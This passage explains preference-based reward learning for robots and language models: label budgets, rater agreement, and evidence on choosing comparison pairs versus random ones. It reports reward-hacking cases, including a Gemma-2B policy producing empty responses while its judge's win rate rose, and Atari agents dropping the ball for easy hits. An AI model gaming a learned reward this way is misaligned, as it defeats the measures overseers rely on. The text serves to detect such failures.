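Even unlimited labels on the 20 pairs would raise the last signal only to 0.89 standard errors, because 20 runs of each policy are too few to average out luck. At 50 labels per pair, matching the top row would take about 190 pairs and 9,500 labels.

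The calculation assumes that the gaps are normally distributed, that pairs and rater errors are independent, and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. If the runs hardly vary, V is close to zero, and labelling the same pair again is about as useful as labelling a new one. If chance outcomes are skewed, as with the Walker's risky leap, the vote can favour the wrong policy. Repeat labels can then help by showing how large each gap is, as they do in ZPG.

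If generating a new pair costs as much as c labels, the best number of labels per pair is √(cW/V), or about 2.2√c in this example. In a fast simulator, c is close to zero and one label per pair is best. On a real robot, two one-minute runs take as long as 30 four-second answers. If robot time and rater time cost the same per minute, c is 30 and the best number is about 12 labels per pair.

### What repeat labels can measure

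Repeats are also worth paying for because they show how reliable the raters are. Two people who judge the same pair agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p). In the example above, this averages only 59% even if nobody presses the wrong key, so low agreement on ordinary pairs is not a sign of carelessness.

Pairs with an obvious better side are more useful for this purpose, because nearly all the disagreement on them comes from mistakes. If each rater presses the wrong key with probability f, two raters agree with probability 1 − 2f(1 − f), which is about 90% for f = 5%, 82% for f = 10% and 68% for f = 20%. With a hundred such pairs, the standard error of the agreement rate is 3 to 5 points, small enough to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 20% one, but barely small enough to distinguish 5% from 10%.

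Asking the same person about a pair twice shows how consistent their answers are. If people give the same answer both times but disagree with each other, they probably want different things from the robot, and a single reward can't satisfy all of them. Swapping the left and right clips the second time also reveals raters who favour one side of the screen.

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone to fly loops using 1,000 comparisons by one person. That person had also written a reward function for the task, but their choices matched it in only 60.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. Merk and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the written reward, which leaves out qualities such as smoothness and timing. They may be right, and the resulting policy did fly loops on a real drone. But in the earlier 1,000-label example, choices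 would match even a perfect reward only about 68% of the time, because many pairs are close in reward. Labelling some of the drone pairs more than once would have shown how much of the mismatch was noise.

The designer also has to decide how to spread the labels over training. Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with equal, shrinking and growing labelling sessions, keeping the total number of labels the same. The first session was twice as large in the shrinking schedule as in the equal one, and half as large in the growing one. With a perfect teacher, neither shrinking nor growing sessions did much better than equal ones on most tasks, so equal sessions are a reasonable default.

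### Early tests of chosen pairs

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine video games from recordings of an expert player and comparisons between clips. They tried choosing clips by the reward model's uncertainty, using the ensemble method from Christiano and colleagues, but went back to random clips because the method did no better and slowed down the reward model's updates. Their paper mentions this in one sentence without figures, so it is hard to know how thorough the test was.

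Three years later, Lee and colleagues got a better result from selecting pairs. On a four-legged robot, with ten training runs per method, choosing pairs by disagreement or predictive entropy led to higher returns than choosing them at random. Choosing pairs only for variety was slower and no better than random.

A simulated teacher declared ties more often for pairs chosen by uncertainty, so the methods that chose them received fewer clear answers from the same 2,000 questions. The robot still learned better with these methods. This is good evidence that selecting pairs can help a policy, but it comes from one robot.

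### Random pairs for language models

The largest recent test is *Random Is Hard to Beat*, which used online DPO to train four language models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The goals were harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. Each run used 10,000 examples and 625 training steps, with three runs per setting.

Automated judges gave all the labels. DeBERTa was the weak reward model, Skywork the strong one and Beaver the one specialised in safety. Some runs used models from the GPT-5 family. The judge that gave the labels also measured the final *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which it chose the trained model over the starting one. As a separate check, the researchers tested every model on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

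Their selection method first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable. From the responses to those prompts, it then picked the pairs with the largest difference in the reward that DPO infers from the policy's probabilities.

The table shows some of the 27 settings, including the most extreme ones.

| Goal, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, chosen | Change in benchmark accuracy, random | Change in benchmark accuracy, chosen |
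|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 55% | 76% | −9.6 points | +0.1 |
| Harmless, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmless, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpful, Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 93% | 72% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Random pairs gave a higher average win rate than chosen pairs in 17 of the 27 settings. Selection helped most clearly on harmlessness with Gemma-2B, where some runs with random pairs collapsed while the runs with chosen pairs kept their benchmark scores. The researchers suggest that selection may make training more stable when the starting model is fragile.

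That may be true, but the full results are less consistent. Average benchmark accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six settings with random pairs and in three with chosen pairs. The standard deviations in these settings are so large that most of the falls probably come from one bad run out of three. If so, about six of the 81 runs with random pairs collapsed, compared with about three of the 81 with chosen pairs, and that difference could easily be chance. In the last row of the table, the collapse happened with the chosen pairs.

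One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy also took 181 seconds with selection, compared with 9 seconds with random choice, a 20.2-fold difference. This is a strong argument against selection when a program supplies labels quickly, but a weaker one when people supply them. A person answering every four seconds would give only 43 answers in the extra 172 seconds, and people need more than four seconds to read two long responses. Selection could still be worthwhile if it saved more than 172 seconds of human time per cycle.

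The study's main limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that it tested only one selection rule. Like picking the largest difference in predicted reward, the rule favours pairs whose answers are already predictable. This is close to the opposite of choosing uncertain pairs, so the rule's failure is little evidence about how information gain or weighted D-optimal design would perform.

### Random pairs for reward models

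Information gain did better in Zhou and Biyik's control tasks, where it significantly beat random choice for three of their five ways of representing uncertainty. Of those three, the ensemble gained by far the most, while the other two gained only 0.03 and 0.04 on the same measure of learning speed. But Zhou and Biyik's own method with random pairs scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with pairs chosen by information gain.

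Selecting pairs also added little time in their setup. A run of their method took about 12 minutes with chosen pairs and 10 with random ones. The large overhead in the language-model tests comes from the selection rule used there, which has to generate and score many extra responses.

The gains disappeared when the labels came from a group of human annotators. None of the five methods learned faster from chosen pairs than from random ones, and none predicted the labels well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which a single reward model can't represent. Annotators' mistakes could have had the same effect. In either case, a benefit measured with a simulated teacher may not carry over to people.

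### What could explain the different results

The candidate pool is probably the most important difference. If 10% of the pairs are useful and the rest provide no information, a perfect selector needs 10% as many labels as random choice. If 80% are useful, it needs 80% as many, and a real selector needs more. A pool of old and new robot runs may resemble the first case, and a pool of fresh responses from a well-trained language model may resemble the second. *Random Is Hard to Beat* favours this explanation for language models.

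The number of labels may matter too. Zhou and Biyik found gains with 60 chosen labels and Lee and colleagues with up to 2,000, while the language-model runs used 10,000 examples. A badly chosen question wastes a larger share of a small budget, and with thousands of labels, random choice eventually covers most of the useful comparisons. The studies also used different tasks and selection rules, so this pattern is only weak evidence.

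Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A selector can improve the reward model without improving the policy, either because the labels concern behaviour the policy has abandoned or because the reward model was already good enough. The similar policies that Zhou and Biyik trained suggest the second reason. For a designer who cares about the policy, faster reward learning isn't proof that selection works.

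For a new task, it seems sensible to start with random pairs from recent runs and add a selection rule only if it does better. A mixture of random and selected pairs is a reasonable compromise. In the drone experiment, Merk and colleagues chose a third of the pairs at random, a third by ensemble disagreement, and a third by pairing a run from before the latest reward update with one from after it. They didn't test this mixture against purely random pairs, so the main reason to use it is that it limits the damage if one of the rules fails.

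### Checks to run during training

The most direct way to check whether selecting pairs helps is to train a second policy on random pairs, keeping the number of labels, the candidate pool and everything else the same. Selection has failed if the second policy performs as well as the first or better. However, one run of each kind is rarely enough. If final returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 100, a true difference of 50 is only 0.8 standard errors with five runs of each kind, and reaching two standard errors takes 32 runs of each.

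Few designers can pay people to label that many runs. A cheaper test is to include random pairs in every labelling session and fit two reward models, one to the labels on random pairs and one to an equal number of labels on pairs the selector chose. The designer then compares how well the two models predict people's answers on held-out random pairs. If the model fitted to the selector's pairs predicts no better, the selector is probably not worth using. This test can reveal a bad selector early, but it doesn't test the policy.

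The reward model also needs regular testing on the policy's current behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues kept about 37% of their labels out of training to detect overfitting, which is a large loss when labels are scarce. The designer can avoid most of this loss by testing the model on each new batch of labels before training on it. Merk and colleagues do something similar, scoring each network in their ensemble on the new labels and resetting the worst one. The test should use the random pairs in the batch, because pairs chosen for disagreement are harder than average and make the model look worse than it is.

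A warning sign is a model that predicts old labels well but does little better than chance on new ones. The designer shouldn't expect 100%, though. If two different raters agree on a share a of randomly chosen pairs, no model can predict more than

½ + √((a − ½)/2)

of single labels on such pairs. With 59% agreement, as in the 1,000-label example, the limit is 71%, and the best achievable accuracy is actually about 68%. A model with 65% accuracy would be doing very well. With only 100 test labels, the standard error is nearly 5 points, so small changes between sessions mean little.

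Calculating this limit requires repeating some pairs, and a tenth of the budget should usually be enough for that. If agreement falls during training, the policy's runs may have become too similar, and longer clips or more varied policies could help. If people start to disagree on obvious pairs, they may be tired or unable to see an important detail. A more elaborate selector isn't needed for either problem.

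The designer should also record the KL between the policies before and after each update. After a sudden jump, the labelled pairs may no longer resemble the policy's behaviour, so the designer should pause training and collect new labels. If the KL stays close to zero over several sessions, the labels are having no effect, perhaps because the learned reward barely distinguishes between the policy's own runs.

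Simple measures of behaviour can reveal a harmful shift that an average KL doesn't explain. In one Gemma-2B run in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps, 59 after 200 and 4 after 300. By step 500, every sampled response was empty. The judge's win rate still rose above 70%. Checking the length of the responses, or reading a few of them, would have revealed the problem long before the end.

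That is also why the final test should measure performance on the real task, without using the reward model or the judge that trained the policy. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and used them to train new agents. In three of the nine games, the new agents did much worse than agents trained while labelling continued. Their predicted reward kept rising while their game scores collapsed.

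A reward model could predict people's answers perfectly and still train an agent to fail in this way. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors labelling for Ibarz and colleagues cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit after the restart.

Some tasks have no score to check against, and a hand-written score may be a poor substitute, as the drone experiment suggests. For these tasks, the designer can ask people who didn't label the training pairs to compare whole runs of the new policy with runs of an earlier policy or of the policy trained on random pairs. They should compare as many different pairs as the budget allows, with one label per pair, and shouldn't know which policy produced which run.
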